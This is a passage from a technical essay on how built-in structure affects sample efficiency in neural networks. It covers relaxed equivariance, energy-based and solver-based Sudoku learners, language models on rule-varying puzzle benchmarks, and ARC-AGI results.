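| Wine (squared error) | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On photographs, the two-path network gets almost all the benefit of convolution. On three of the four tables, its error is between those of the other two networks, so an unhelpful preference may still do some harm, though results varied a lot between runs.

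Results on simulated robots were also mixed. When predicting 100 steps ahead, the two-path network had a lower error than an ordinary network for a swimming robot (2.75% versus 3.9%) but a higher error for a four-legged one (20% versus 16%). The two-path network also took 45 minutes to train, compared with 15 for the ordinary network. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (2025) notes that relaxed architectures of this kind often need more parameters to match simpler ones.

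### Sharing weights less strictly

For large images, a free path that connects every pixel to every other has too many weights to be practical. Wang, Walters and Yu (2022), in *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics*, loosen the weight sharing itself. Instead of applying one filter everywhere, their network blends a few shared filters, usually three, in proportions that depend on the position h:

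filter at h = w₁(h)·Ψ₁ + w₂(h)·Ψ₂ + w₃(h)·Ψ₃

If the proportions are the same everywhere, the result is an ordinary shared filter and the symmetry is exact. Training starts from similar proportions and penalises differences between them. The same method works for rotations and changes of scale.

They also prove a lower bound on a strict network's error when a symmetry is only approximate. Suppose the true answers for an input and its rotated copy differ by an amount e after one answer is rotated back. The network must then be wrong by at least e/2 on one of the two inputs, just as the potential with a distance cutoff had to give the wrong energy for the ions at one of the two distances.

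In a simulation of rising smoke, the inflow could come from any of four directions, with slightly different buoyancy for each. When predicting later moments of the same simulations, an ordinary convolutional network had an error of 1.21, a strictly rotation-equivariant one 1.05, a residual pathway network 0.96, and the network with blended filters 0.80. On new simulations, the errors were 1.10, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.67, in the same order, so the strict network beat the residual pathway network. The blended filters also did best on measurements of real jet flows. On ocean currents, all the networks performed about equally well, probably because rotational symmetry gave little advantage there.

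### Loosening a constraint that is true

A relaxed network can do better even when the symmetry is exact. In *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise objects from 300 points on their surfaces. In one dataset the objects had random orientations, and in the other they all stood the same way up.

| Network | Accuracy, random orientations | Accuracy, aligned |
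|---|---|---|
| Strictly equivariant | 68% | 68% |
| Residual pathway | 77% | 89% |
| Relaxation learned for each layer | 80% | 90% |

The gain on aligned objects comes from orientation, which helps to identify them but which the strict network discards. Random orientations don't help to identify objects, so the gain there probably comes from the free path making training easier. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) proves that restricting a network to symmetric functions can create false minima, where training stops although better weights exist. A free path may let training escape these minima.

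But a network that keeps its free path is no longer exactly equivariant in use, as *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) points out. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) describes the penalty's strength as "a tunable dial, not a free lunch". To restore exact equivariance, some methods remove the free path at the end of training, which requires the designer to know that the symmetry is exact.

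Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues use the training data to set how far each layer can depart from exact symmetry. A learned factor scales each layer's unconstrained path, and they prove that this factor ends up no larger than a multiple of the distance between the layer's data and a perfectly symmetric version of that data. The factors went to zero when objects were randomly oriented, making the finished network equivariant, but some layers kept their unconstrained paths when objects were aligned. On recordings of people running, where approximate symmetry works best, the method reduced an equivariant network's error from 33.9 to 22.6. An earlier method, which loosened the constraint during training but restored it afterwards, reduced the error to 32.6.

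### What a preference costs in examples

Wilson, who co-wrote the residual pathway paper, uses polynomials to make the general case for soft constraints. A polynomial of degree 15 can follow almost any curve but easily overfits. The remedy is to penalise the coefficients of higher powers of x more heavily. If the penalty doubles with each power, for example, the coefficient of x¹⁰ is penalised 1,024 times as heavily as the constant term. Wilson fitted three kinds of curve with a polynomial of degree 2 and two of degree 15, one with the penalty and one without. On average over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did as well as the others or better at every dataset size.

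The theory behind this starts by assigning each function h a probability P(h) before any data arrive. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ, every function satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)],

where n is the number of examples. The guarantee for a function depends on its own probability, not on how many other functions the class contains. A designer can therefore enlarge the class at little cost, as long as the added functions get little probability.

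For functions that fit every example, the earlier formula for the grid checker also holds with ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. We can therefore calculate how a soft constraint affects the number of examples needed in Sudoku, as in the following original illustration. The learner has the 810 edges built in, treats the digits as interchangeable and applies one rule to all restricted pairs. It must learn from examples whether the puzzle also restricts some of the other 2,430 pairs, and it returns the most probable rule that fits those examples. As before, ε = δ = 0.01.

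| Belief about extra restricted pairs | Examples for ordinary Sudoku | Examples for the diagonal variant |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | about 600 | no number is enough |
| Probably none, otherwise any number | about 670 | about 27,000 |
| Every set of pairs is equally likely | about 169,000 | about 169,000 |

The learner in the middle row gives half its probability to there being no extra pairs. It splits the other half evenly among the possible numbers of extra pairs, from 1 to 2,430, and then splits each number's share evenly among all sets of that size. If the designer is right, this learner needs 70 more examples than one with the built-in constraint. If the designer has forgotten the diagonals, it can still find all 54 missing pairs, with about a sixth of the examples it would need without any preference.

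Real training doesn't search for the most probable rule, and a penalty on weights only roughly corresponds to a probability over rules. But Wilson reports a similar pattern for residual pathways on molecules, where a soft preference led to nearly perfect rotational symmetry after very little data.

### Putting the preference in the starting weights

A network's initial weights can also carry a bias. They are normally random, and Li and colleagues' proof that fully connected networks need many examples depends on that randomness. Designers can instead set the weights by *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly. In earlier work on linguistic rules, this reduced the number of examples needed to learn a new rule from about 20,000 to 100.

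Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether very different architectures could acquire the same bias this way. For each practice task, the network takes a single training step,

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ),

where θ is the list of starting weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the error on the task's few examples, and α holds a separate step size for each weight (⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry). The program then measures the error of the new weights θ′ on other examples of the same task, and adjusts θ and α to reduce it. After thousands of tasks, one step from θ is enough to learn a typical new one.

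The researchers meta-trained 430 models of four kinds: fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers, and LSTMs, which read their input in sequence and keep a memory. They compared these with networks trained from random weights for up to 200 steps.

The first task was to learn a concept such as "red and not striped" from a few of 16 objects. With five examples, networks that started from random weights reached 64% to 73% accuracy after 200 steps, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects appeared as pictures or as lists of features. Networks that started from meta-learned weights reached 82% to 86% in one step across all these combinations, and about 96% with 15 examples. The meta-learned weights therefore almost eliminated the influence of the architecture when the new tasks came from the same source as the practice tasks.

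Architecture mattered more for recognising handwriting. Each network had to tell apart 20 unfamiliar characters after seeing five examples of each, so guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Practised on 30 alphabets | Practised on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
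| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning brought the transformer's performance close to the convolutional network's, but only when the training tasks covered a wide range of alphabets. When they covered only ancient scripts, the transformer did worse than even the fully connected network. The convolutional network's score fell by only five points, because its architecture treats a stroke the same way wherever it appears and doesn't have to learn this from the training tasks.

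No architecture helped when the new tasks were very different from the practice tasks. In the third experiment, networks had to learn the remainder of x after division by a number m, for x from 0 to 99. After practising on odd values of m, they did reasonably well on even ones, with squared errors between 0.9 and 2.5 from 20 examples. After practising on values of m up to 20, they failed on values from 21 to 40, with errors above 50. Even when they saw a noisy answer for every x, their errors ranged from 52 to 113, compared with 22 to 49 for randomly started networks after ten steps. One LSTM kept fitting curves like those from its practice tasks, although the new examples clearly didn't fit them.

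Data can in principle override starting weights, but these networks had only one step to do it. The designer also has to supply the practice tasks, and the range of those tasks limits the biases the network learns.

### Learning the 810 pairs from solved grids

The designer can also build in the form that rules take and leave the rules themselves to training. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, do this with a model called CRAM, based on a method from the 1980s. CRAM assigns every filled grid x an *energy*, a number that should be low for correct grids:

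E(x) = Σ Kᵢⱼ[xᵢ, xⱼ] + Σ Bᵢ[xᵢ]

The first sum runs over all 3,240 pairs of cells. Kᵢⱼ is a 9×9 table with the cost of each combination of digits in cells i and j, and Bᵢ gives the cost of each digit in cell i alone. Together, K and B contain 263,169 adjustable numbers. The pair tables have the same form as those of the least constrained grid checker, which assumes only that rules concern pairs, but they contain costs instead of yes or no.

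All costs start at zero. To train them, the program takes a solved grid and considers each cell that was empty in the puzzle, leaving all the others as they are. It computes the energy with each of the nine digits in that cell and converts the energies into probabilities:

probability of digit a = e^(−E with a) / Σ_b e^(−E with b)

Training then adjusts the costs so that the correct digit becomes more probable. Two cells in the same row never hold equal digits, so training keeps raising the cost of that combination. Cells that aren't peers can hold equal digits, and a solved grid contains 324 such pairs among the 2,430 pairs of cells that aren't peers. The examples don't justify a cost for equal digits in these pairs, and a small penalty on every cost sets the unneeded ones to exactly zero.

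Hoover and colleagues trained CRAM on 1,000 solved Sudoku grids, relabelling the digits at random in each of 32 updates. They didn't tell it which cells form a row, column or box. In every run, it learned to penalise equal digits in exactly the 810 correct pairs of cells, with zero penalty for all other pairs. Training took 42 milliseconds on one H200 graphics processor, excluding program start-up.

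To solve a new puzzle, CRAM keeps the clues fixed, fills the other cells at random and then changes one cell at a time. It mostly picks cells with unusually high energy, such as a cell containing one of two 7s in the same row, and draws a new digit, favouring digits that give the cell low energy. Some moves raise the energy, which helps the search escape dead ends. Four searches run in parallel and stop as soon as one reaches an energy as low as that of the training solutions.

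CRAM solved 99.996% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. In more than 1.2 million attempts over three training runs, it ran out of moves 51 times and never stopped at a wrong grid. It matched each looped model's best accuracy with at most 1/282 of that model's computation per puzzle.

Much of this efficiency comes from training without search. When the researchers trained the same energy function by tracing errors back through ten steps of solving, it solved only 48.8% of the puzzles after about five hours.

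CRAM also needed few puzzles, reaching 98% accuracy with 30 different ones, while the next best model, also energy-based, needed 700. But every model in this comparison received 99 variants of each puzzle, made by rearranging rows and columns as well as relabelling digits. These variants contain information about the grid's structure, because the program that generates them must be written to swap only certain rows. The main result, with 1,000 puzzles and relabelling alone, is therefore better evidence that CRAM can find the rules by itself. With fewer than ten puzzles, the looped model TRM did better than CRAM.

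A designer who knows the rules can skip even this training. If each pair of equal digits in peer cells adds 1 to the energy and nothing else adds to it, the energy is the number of conflicts in the grid. With this one hand-set weight, the same search solved every test puzzle, using about a nineteenth of the computation. Hoover and colleagues conclude that a high score on such benchmarks shows only that a model has learned a few rules about pairs of cells.

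### Exact solvers and pictures of digits

Defresne and colleagues, whose network learned from 100 solved grids, also represent rules as tables of penalties for pairs of cells. They use an exact solver, rather than small random changes, to find the grid with the lowest total penalty. The solver is a conventional program that can prove no other grid has a lower total. This gave 100% accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles. The method can also learn from puzzles with many solutions, and it has been applied to protein design problems with more than 1,000 positions and 20 options for each. Since the learned rules are explicit, users can inspect them and add others after training. Someone who had forgotten the diagonals could add the 54 missing pairs by hand.

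Defresne and colleagues' training is similar to CRAM's but addresses a weakness of predicting one cell from all the others. Suppose a cell has a 7 in its row and another in its column. Once the network has learned the row rule, it gives the 7 almost no probability, so this grid teaches it little about the column rule. Defresne and colleagues hide some of the other cells at random, so the 7 in the row is sometimes hidden and the network has to use the column rule to exclude a 7. In Hoover and colleagues' comparison, the versions with and without hidden cells both solved at least 99.99% of Sudoku-Extreme, and the version without them trained about four times as fast.

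An earlier system, *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019), built the solver into the network as a layer. The layer searches for true/false values that satisfy as many logical clauses as possible, and Wang, Donti and colleagues smoothed the problem so that training could pass errors back through it. *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (2021) explains that many similar systems require the designer to supply the clauses, whereas SATNet learns them. SATNet learned 9×9 Sudoku from examples alone and, combined with a convolutional network, also solved puzzles given as pictures of handwritten digits.

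The result on pictures depended on labels for the pictured digits. The solved grids supplied these labels because they include the digits given as clues. *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) criticised this. Defresne and colleagues summarise its finding that SATNet was ineffective without the labels, so it had not learned to recognise digits from the logic of the puzzle. Their own method can learn without these labels because it allows for solutions with missing cells.

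### Rules that pairs cannot express

CRAM's designers assumed that the rules concern pairs of cells, but they didn't have to know which pairs restrict each other. They assumed more for other puzzles.

| Puzzle | Form fixed by the designers | Trainable numbers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | a table for every pair of cells | 263,169 | 99.996% |
| N-Queens, 8×8 | one cost per relative position, the same across the board | 113 | 99.95% |
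| 30×30 mazes with one path | costs between nearby cells only, the same across the maze | 18 | 100% |

Some rules can't be expressed through pairs of cells. Suppose three cells can each hold a 1 or a 2, and their sum must be even. The permitted combinations are 1-1-2, 1-2-1, 2-1-1 and 2-2-2, and the forbidden ones are 1-1-1, 1-2-2, 2-1-2 and 2-2-1. For any two cells, each of the four possible pairs of digits occurs once among the permitted combinations and once among the forbidden ones. The permitted combinations therefore have the same total energy as the forbidden ones, whatever energies are assigned to the pairs. Energies for single digits cancel in the same way. So no choice of energies can give every permitted combination a lower energy than every forbidden one, and more examples don't help.

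Some rules about sums do not have this problem, because a pairwise energy can represent them with graded penalties. Suppose three cells a, b and c must add up to 15. The energy (a + b + c − 15)² is zero only for correct combinations, and multiplying it out gives no terms with more than two cells. A list of forbidden pairs could not express this rule, because 5-5-6 is wrong although each pair in it also occurs in a correct combination. To use this energy, the designer would have to stop relabelling the digits during training, since relabelling changes the sums.

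Adding a hidden cell makes it possible to represent the even-sum rule using only penalties on pairs of cells. The hidden cell could take four values, one for each permitted combination, and each visible cell would incur a penalty if it disagreed with the hidden one. But the designer has to decide to include the hidden cell, and the training examples don't show what it should contain. Defresne and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a method that learns rules about how many of a group of yes/no variables may be true. Such rules can cover any number of variables, but the designer has to set the maximum number of rules and hidden variables in advance.

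Hoover and colleagues needed hidden variables for harder mazes. In a maze with only one path, CRAM starts with every open cell marked as part of the path and removes dead ends until only the solution remains. The search has to start this way because an empty maze has a lower energy than the correct path. In mazes with loops, removing dead ends can't determine which way round a loop is shorter, and CRAM solved none of them.

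The researchers then added a hidden number for each open cell, which the program repeatedly replaces with

z = (sum of the neighbours' z) / m,

adding 1 to the sum at the goal. The learned number m is greater than 4, so z shrinks with distance from the goal, and the model can use it to find the shorter way. With only 11 more parameters, it solved 999 of the 1,000 test mazes in each of three runs. But it worked because the designers knew that distance to the goal mattered. When they let the model learn an input for each type of cell, instead of providing one at the goal, it solved none of the mazes they used for development.

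They expect CRAM's simple energy to perform poorly on ARC-AGI, where the rule changes from puzzle to puzzle and can depend on quantities that the grid doesn't show directly. It is still an open question how a model could learn such hidden quantities without knowing the task's design in advance.

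## Giving the rules as input: what the trade-off means for general learners

CRAM solved mazes with loops only after Hoover and colleagues gave it a hidden quantity that they knew would matter. Designers who want one system to handle many tasks can't do that for every task. They can instead leave the rules out of the network and supply them with each problem, as a graph, a formula or text. The network then learns how to use the rules it receives. If a Sudoku puzzle adds a rule about its diagonals, only the input has to change.

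### What a rule language leaves out

Salvatori and colleagues' message-passing network comes close to this. It applies the same functions to any graph, so a user could add the 54 diagonal edges and run it without retraining, although the procedure it learned might work less well on the new graph. But an edge in its Sudoku graph can only mean that two cells must differ, so a user can't add one that means "this digit is double that one". The designer of such a system no longer chooses the rules but still decides which kinds of rule users can state, and any other kind is an unmodelled constraint.

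Logical formulas can express a much wider range of rules. For Sudoku, each combination of a cell and a digit becomes a true-or-false variable, which makes 729 variables. Eighty-one clauses require every cell to contain a digit, and 810×9 = 7,290 more prevent the 810 restricted pairs of cells from sharing any of the nine digits. The diagonals add 54 pairs, which need another 54×9 = 486 clauses. CRAM's pairwise energies can't represent the rule that three cells must have an even sum, but a logical formula can do so with four clauses, each excluding one forbidden combination.

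A language may also be able to express a rule in principle, but only in a form too long to write down. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains*, prove this for a simple rule: a sequence of k symbols must be followed by an exact copy of itself. If there are four possible symbols, a checker that reads from left to right needs at least 4^k internal states to store the first half, or over a million for k = 10. A graph that joins each symbol to its copy needs only k tables of 16 entries. When n values must all differ, the left-to-right checker is smaller. For a row of Sudoku, it needs one state for each set of values already used, or 2⁹ = 512, whereas a single table covering all nine cells would have 9⁹ entries, about 387 million.

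Designers of neural networks for vehicle routing often offer a fixed set of rules instead. In *MVMoE*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) described delivery problems by which of five rules they include: vehicle capacities, time windows, limits on route length, goods to collect on the way, and vehicles that needn't return to the depot. They trained one network on six combinations of these rules and tested it on ten others. Splitting parts of the network into several specialised sub-networks improved its routes on the unseen combinations. But every rule in those combinations had already appeared in training, and no combination of the five can express a rule such as a ban on two kinds of goods sharing a truck.

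### Rules in words

Ordinary language can state almost any rule. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Sakana AI used this in a benchmark where nearly every puzzle has its own rules. The benchmark has 100 puzzles, with 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 and 70 on 9×9. Twenty of the 100 are hard ordinary Sudokus, and the rest are variants. The model receives the rules, any given digits and a written description of the lines and dots drawn on the grid, with each cell identified by its row and column.

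Some variants use common rules, such as an arrow whose digits must add up to the digit in its circle. Others have stranger rules. Sakana AI (2025) describes one puzzle in which the solver must find a rat's path through a maze of teleporters, and another in which the solver must break the rules shown on the grid. Familiar rules can also interact in new ways. In a puzzle called *Ascension*, the grid starts empty, and the solver has to notice that the arrows and a rule about chess knights' moves together force five circled digits to increase from one to the next. An expert noticed this in about four and a half minutes, but none of the language models that Seely and colleagues tested made progress.

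The best model in May 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini, solved 14 of the 100 puzzles when it had to answer in a single response. Eleven of these were 4×4 and two were 9×9, and no other model solved a 9×9 puzzle this way. The most common failure was a confident wrong answer. Some models also answered that the puzzle lacked information, perhaps because many variants start with few digits or none.

*Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5, did better, solving 33%. That score predates the GPT-6 models.

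*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) contains 300 puzzles of 20 types, each type with its own rules. GPT-5.2 tried 84 of these puzzles in two ways. It solved 20.2% in a single response, and 56.0% when it could make moves one at a time and use a program that showed which rule it had broken and where. The attempts with feedback cost $9.74 each on average. The program had the rules of every puzzle type built in, so some of the gain came from structure outside the model.

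General models are also much less efficient than specialised ones when the rules are familiar. The looped transformer in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026), which has 800,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 puzzles and solved 99.999% of the 422,786 in the Sudoku-Extreme test set. In October 2026, on a sample of 50 puzzles, the general model GPT-6 Astra solved 68% at $1.42 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44% at $0.19 each. However, the small transformer can't take a new rule as input. If a rule about the diagonals were added, someone would have to collect new examples and train it again.

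A language model can also use the constraint graph to organise its reasoning. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, ran a copy of a small language model for each cell, all in parallel. When a copy has worked out its digit, it sends the digit to the cells in the same row, column and box, then stops. On a 25×25 grid, each copy therefore communicates with 64 others instead of all 624, which shortens the text it must process. The system solved 72% of 25×25 puzzles, compared with 20% for GPT-5 Pro without tools.

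That comparison favours the small model. All the puzzles could be solved by repeatedly filling in cells with only one remaining candidate. Liu and colleagues trained the small model on solutions from a program that follows this procedure, and tested GPT-5 Pro, which had no such training, on only 20 puzzles of each size. The result still shows that a general architecture can benefit from a constraint graph without having it in its weights.

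### Translating the rules for an exact solver

A language model can also read the rules and leave the search to a conventional program. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) had models translate puzzles into Answer Set Programming (ASP), a formal language in which the user states what must be true and a solver finds the answers. The model receives the solver's output and either accepts it or rewrites the program. On Sudoku-Bench, the three best systems that used a solver this way solved between 67% and 75% of the puzzles, while the same models solved between 8% and 15% on their own.

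Seely and colleagues designed the benchmark for models without tools, because a solver can easily solve many of the puzzles, including *Ascension*, once someone has stated the rules formally. The two sets of scores therefore measure different abilities. A solver doesn't make every puzzle easy, though. Seely and colleagues describe a group of variants whose rules are hard to turn into a formal constraint problem, such as those that depend on understanding a story.

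Mistakes in translation caused most of the remaining failures. Across three sets of puzzles, the four strongest models left 258 faulty programs after revision. Of these, 27 failed to run or ran out of time, 104 had no solution, and 127 solved the wrong problem. This last kind of failure resembles the missing diagonals. If the model leaves a rule out of its translation, the solver finds a grid that satisfies all the others, and its output doesn't show that a rule is missing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most reliable model, was wrong in 5% of the cases where it accepted the solver's answer, and the least reliable was wrong in 37%.

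Some failures came from the formal language itself. People often reason with rules that have exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins", and withdraw a conclusion when they learn more. ASP can express such rules directly, but satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), another widely used formal language, can't, because adding a fact in SMT never cancels a conclusion. Ishay and Lee compared the two on a test of reasoning with exceptions, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The models averaged 92.9% with ASP and 35.8% with SMT, where they answered "unknown" to nearly every question. They averaged 59.0% without any solver, so using an exact solver with an unsuitable language lowered their accuracy. On hard logic-grid puzzles, which both languages can express, the models did better with SMT (84.0%) than with ASP (75.2%).

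Kong and colleagues argue that designers should rely on exact solvers or checkers whenever the rules are strict and known, checking an answer takes little computation, and mistakes have serious consequences. Their strongest evidence comes from testing networks on puzzles unlike those they trained on. SATNet, the network with a built-in logic layer, solved 98.3% of test puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, like those in its training set, but only 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34. A newer network called AKOrN solved 89.5% of the harder puzzles, but only by generating 4,096 answers to each and choosing among them. A short program that checks rows, columns and boxes would have caught every remaining mistake.

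Kong and colleagues also argue that a neural network gives no reliable sign of which answers are wrong. Davis and colleagues' transformer is a partial counterexample. It determines whether a grid is solved without a program that encodes the rules, and it gave a wrong answer in only 4 of 1.27 million attempts. When it couldn't find the solution, it almost always returned no answer. But its test puzzles came from the same collection as its training puzzles, whereas Kong and colleagues' claim is about unfamiliar ones. They say that a purely neural system with less than 1% errors on such puzzles would refute the claim.

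Kong and colleagues' most striking figure is much weaker evidence. They write that a system called NeurASP needed 25 training examples, compared with 216,000 for Palm and colleagues' recurrent relational network. NeurASP combines a network that reads pictures of digits with an ASP solver that already has the rules of Sudoku, so the 25 examples only teach it to recognise digits. Kong and colleagues say the recurrent relational network has to learn both to see and to reason, but Palm and colleagues gave it the digits as numbers. It also has the constraint graph built in, so it doesn't learn all the rules from data either. Palm and colleagues generated 216,000 puzzles but used 180,000 of them for training.

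The two systems therefore learn almost entirely different things. Kong and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the difference is the benefit of stating the rules, which turns a reasoning task into the easier task of reading digits. That is a good argument for stating rules that everyone knows, but the ratio of 8,640 between the two numbers doesn't measure how many examples a learner saves on one task. Gao and Huang's 4×4 solvers give a better idea of that saving, since they needed 1,000 puzzles with the relations and 16,000 without, though the solvers also differed in other ways.

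### Enforcing rules while a model writes

Su and Zhang combine a language model with exact rules more closely. They use *diffusion language models*, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps, in any order. Such a model predicts each blank separately, so its favourite choices may conflict. Their program, FactorDLM, changes the probability of a complete answer x to one proportional to

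e^(Σᵢ uᵢ(xᵢ) + Σₐ fₐ(x)),

where uᵢ(xᵢ) is the model's score for putting xᵢ in blank i. The term fₐ(x) is 0 if the answer satisfies rule a and minus infinity if it doesn't, so an answer that breaks any rule has a probability of zero.

Suppose two cells in one row can each hold a 7 or an 8. The model gives the 7 a probability of 0.6 in the first cell and 0.7 in the second, so choosing each value separately puts a 7 in both. The two valid answers are 7-8, with a weight of 0.6×0.3 = 0.18, and 8-7, with a weight of 0.4×0.7 = 0.28. FactorDLM chooses 8-7. At each step, it computes the best complete answer that satisfies all the rules, keeps the values the model is most confident about, and has the model predict the other blanks again.

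With the program, every output satisfied every stated rule across nine kinds of task, compared with between 0% and 79% of outputs without it. The program added at most 7% to the running time. On 4×4 Sudoku, two models went from solving 26.9% and 33.7% of the puzzles to solving all of them. But each puzzle has only one solution, so the program rules out every other grid and would return the right one whatever the model predicted. Su and Zhang point out this weakness in several standard tests.

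To find out what the model contributes, they also built tasks with many valid answers. In one, the model must combine numbers into an expression that gives a target value. The rules ensure the expression is well formed and uses different numbers, but don't cover the arithmetic. All the expressions were valid, but only about 1% hit the target, the same as with random choices. Generating several valid expressions and choosing the one the model rated highest raised this to 3–9%. The same method helped more on a meeting-scheduling task, where many valid plans differ in quality, raising one model's score from 55.8% to 75.3%.

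The method is also limited in the rules it can handle. Before it starts, the program computes how large its tables would become and rejects the problem if they would be too large, which happened for 110 of 1,483 chessboards in the N-Queens test. A user at least finds out that the method can't handle the rule, whereas a network with a missing rule returns an answer anyway.

### The case for flexibility

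Exact solvers help when someone can state the rules. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, questions how much else designers should build in. Sutton argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a task into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually overtook those programs. On this view, designers should build in the ability to discover structure rather than structure they have already found.

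AlphaFold 3, which dropped built-in geometry to model more than proteins, and PET, which learns rotations from data, both fit that pattern. The language models that solve Sudoku variants were likewise not designed around rows and boxes.

But Sutton's examples also contain a good deal of built-in structure. The chess and Go programs were given the rules of the game and used search and learning to find good moves. Human advice on how to play well became unnecessary. Similarly, a Sudoku network that is given the 810 edges still has to learn how to reason with them. Sutton also acknowledges that successful vision networks of the time kept convolution and some invariances.

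Goldblum and colleagues offer a more theoretical defence of flexibility, arguing that a single bias towards simplicity suits many real tasks. In their experiments, even randomly initialised language models were biased towards simple sequences. This supports the use of general architectures, but it also shows that they have a bias before training. A designer who chooses a transformer therefore also chooses its biases, including any that nobody has documented.

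The other difficulty is that cheaper computation, on which Sutton's argument depends, doesn't produce more experimental measurements of a rare disease or an unusual material. When trained on few distinct examples, Brehmer and colleagues' standard transformer needed data augmentation to match the equivariant one, and augmentation works only if the designers know the symmetry. When nobody knows it, a general learner needs data from another source, usually pretraining on other tasks.

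### ARC-AGI as a test of generality

Each ARC-AGI puzzle has a different, unstated rule, which the solver has to infer from a few pairs of coloured grids. François Chollet introduced the benchmark in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

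A designer can't build in a rule that changes from puzzle to puzzle, so the small looped models of 2025 drew attention when they did well on the first version of the benchmark. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, describes such networks as extremely small for their performance. Its August 2025 analysis of HRM, one of these models, found that the two-level design contributed little, since an ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points. Repeatedly refining the answer and using transformed copies of the puzzles mattered more. HRM also kept most of its score when trained only on the test puzzles' example pairs, so little of its performance came from knowledge carried over from other puzzles.

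A later experiment casts doubt on the importance of loops too. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* trained an eight-layer transformer without loops on about 1,000 puzzles. The transformer solved 44% of the public test puzzles, about the same as TRM. Training it from scratch and answering all the test puzzles took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics processor, which cost 67 cents to rent. A model can therefore reach this score without loops, though they may still be useful, because the two models also differ in other respects.

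The experiment's results are good evidence for built-in structure, even though the writer calls designing biases into a model bad and regrets using augmentation. The transformer encodes each cell's position in three dimensions, and its score fell from 44% to 24% when the cells were numbered in a single sequence instead. Removing the learned list of numbers that identifies each puzzle also reduced the score to 24%. The three-dimensional positions and the puzzle identifiers are both choices about how to represent the task. Together with augmentation, they supply knowledge that 1,000 puzzles may be too few to teach.

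Much of small models' success also comes from training on the test puzzles' example pairs. A transformer with 50 million parameters, published as *arc tiny transformer models*, solved 9.0% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it answered directly. It solved 47.75% after further training on those pairs, with 128 candidate answers generated from transformed versions of each puzzle. A version with 440 million parameters, trained on fewer tokens, solved only 9.25% when it answered directly.

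Models trained on vast, general datasets score far higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports verified scores for a model that Anthropic released in July. In November 2026, ARC Prize verified an even higher score on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

| System | Training data | Known training effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | ARC puzzles, about 1,000 copies of each | about 576 million examples processed | 44.6% | 7.8% |
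| Transformer without loops | about 1,000 puzzles, with transformed copies | 1.5 hours on one processor | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | large general collections | undisclosed | 97.5% | 90.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | large general collections | undisclosed | not given | 95.8% |

The figure for TRM comes from *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), which reports that TRM trained for roughly 750,000 steps with 768 examples each. A model that needs few distinct puzzles can therefore still need a lot of computation. TRM's size is also open to dispute. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* notes that the usual count of 7 million parameters leaves out more than 100 million trained numbers that identify individual puzzles.

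General models improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. On the standard setup, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so part of the difficulty lay in how the model interacted with the games and kept track of them. TRM has no comparable score because it turns one grid into another and cannot act in a game.

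These results are strong evidence that flexible models can learn to infer unfamiliar rules, but they don't show how much of the difference between the systems comes from architecture. The small models train on the example pairs from all the test puzzles together, while a general model is usually given each test puzzle only when it has to solve it. The small models' scores in the table are for public puzzles, while Claude Opus 5's are for a partly private set. Using private puzzles matters for language models because the answers to the public ones are on the internet.

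The general models may also have practised on similar puzzles. Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3, and The Decoder considers targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. If a laboratory trains a model on many similar artificial puzzles, a high score reflects that practice as well as any general ability to learn. Nobody can compare a model's sample efficiency with that of a network trained on 1,000 puzzles without knowing how many such puzzles the model has seen.

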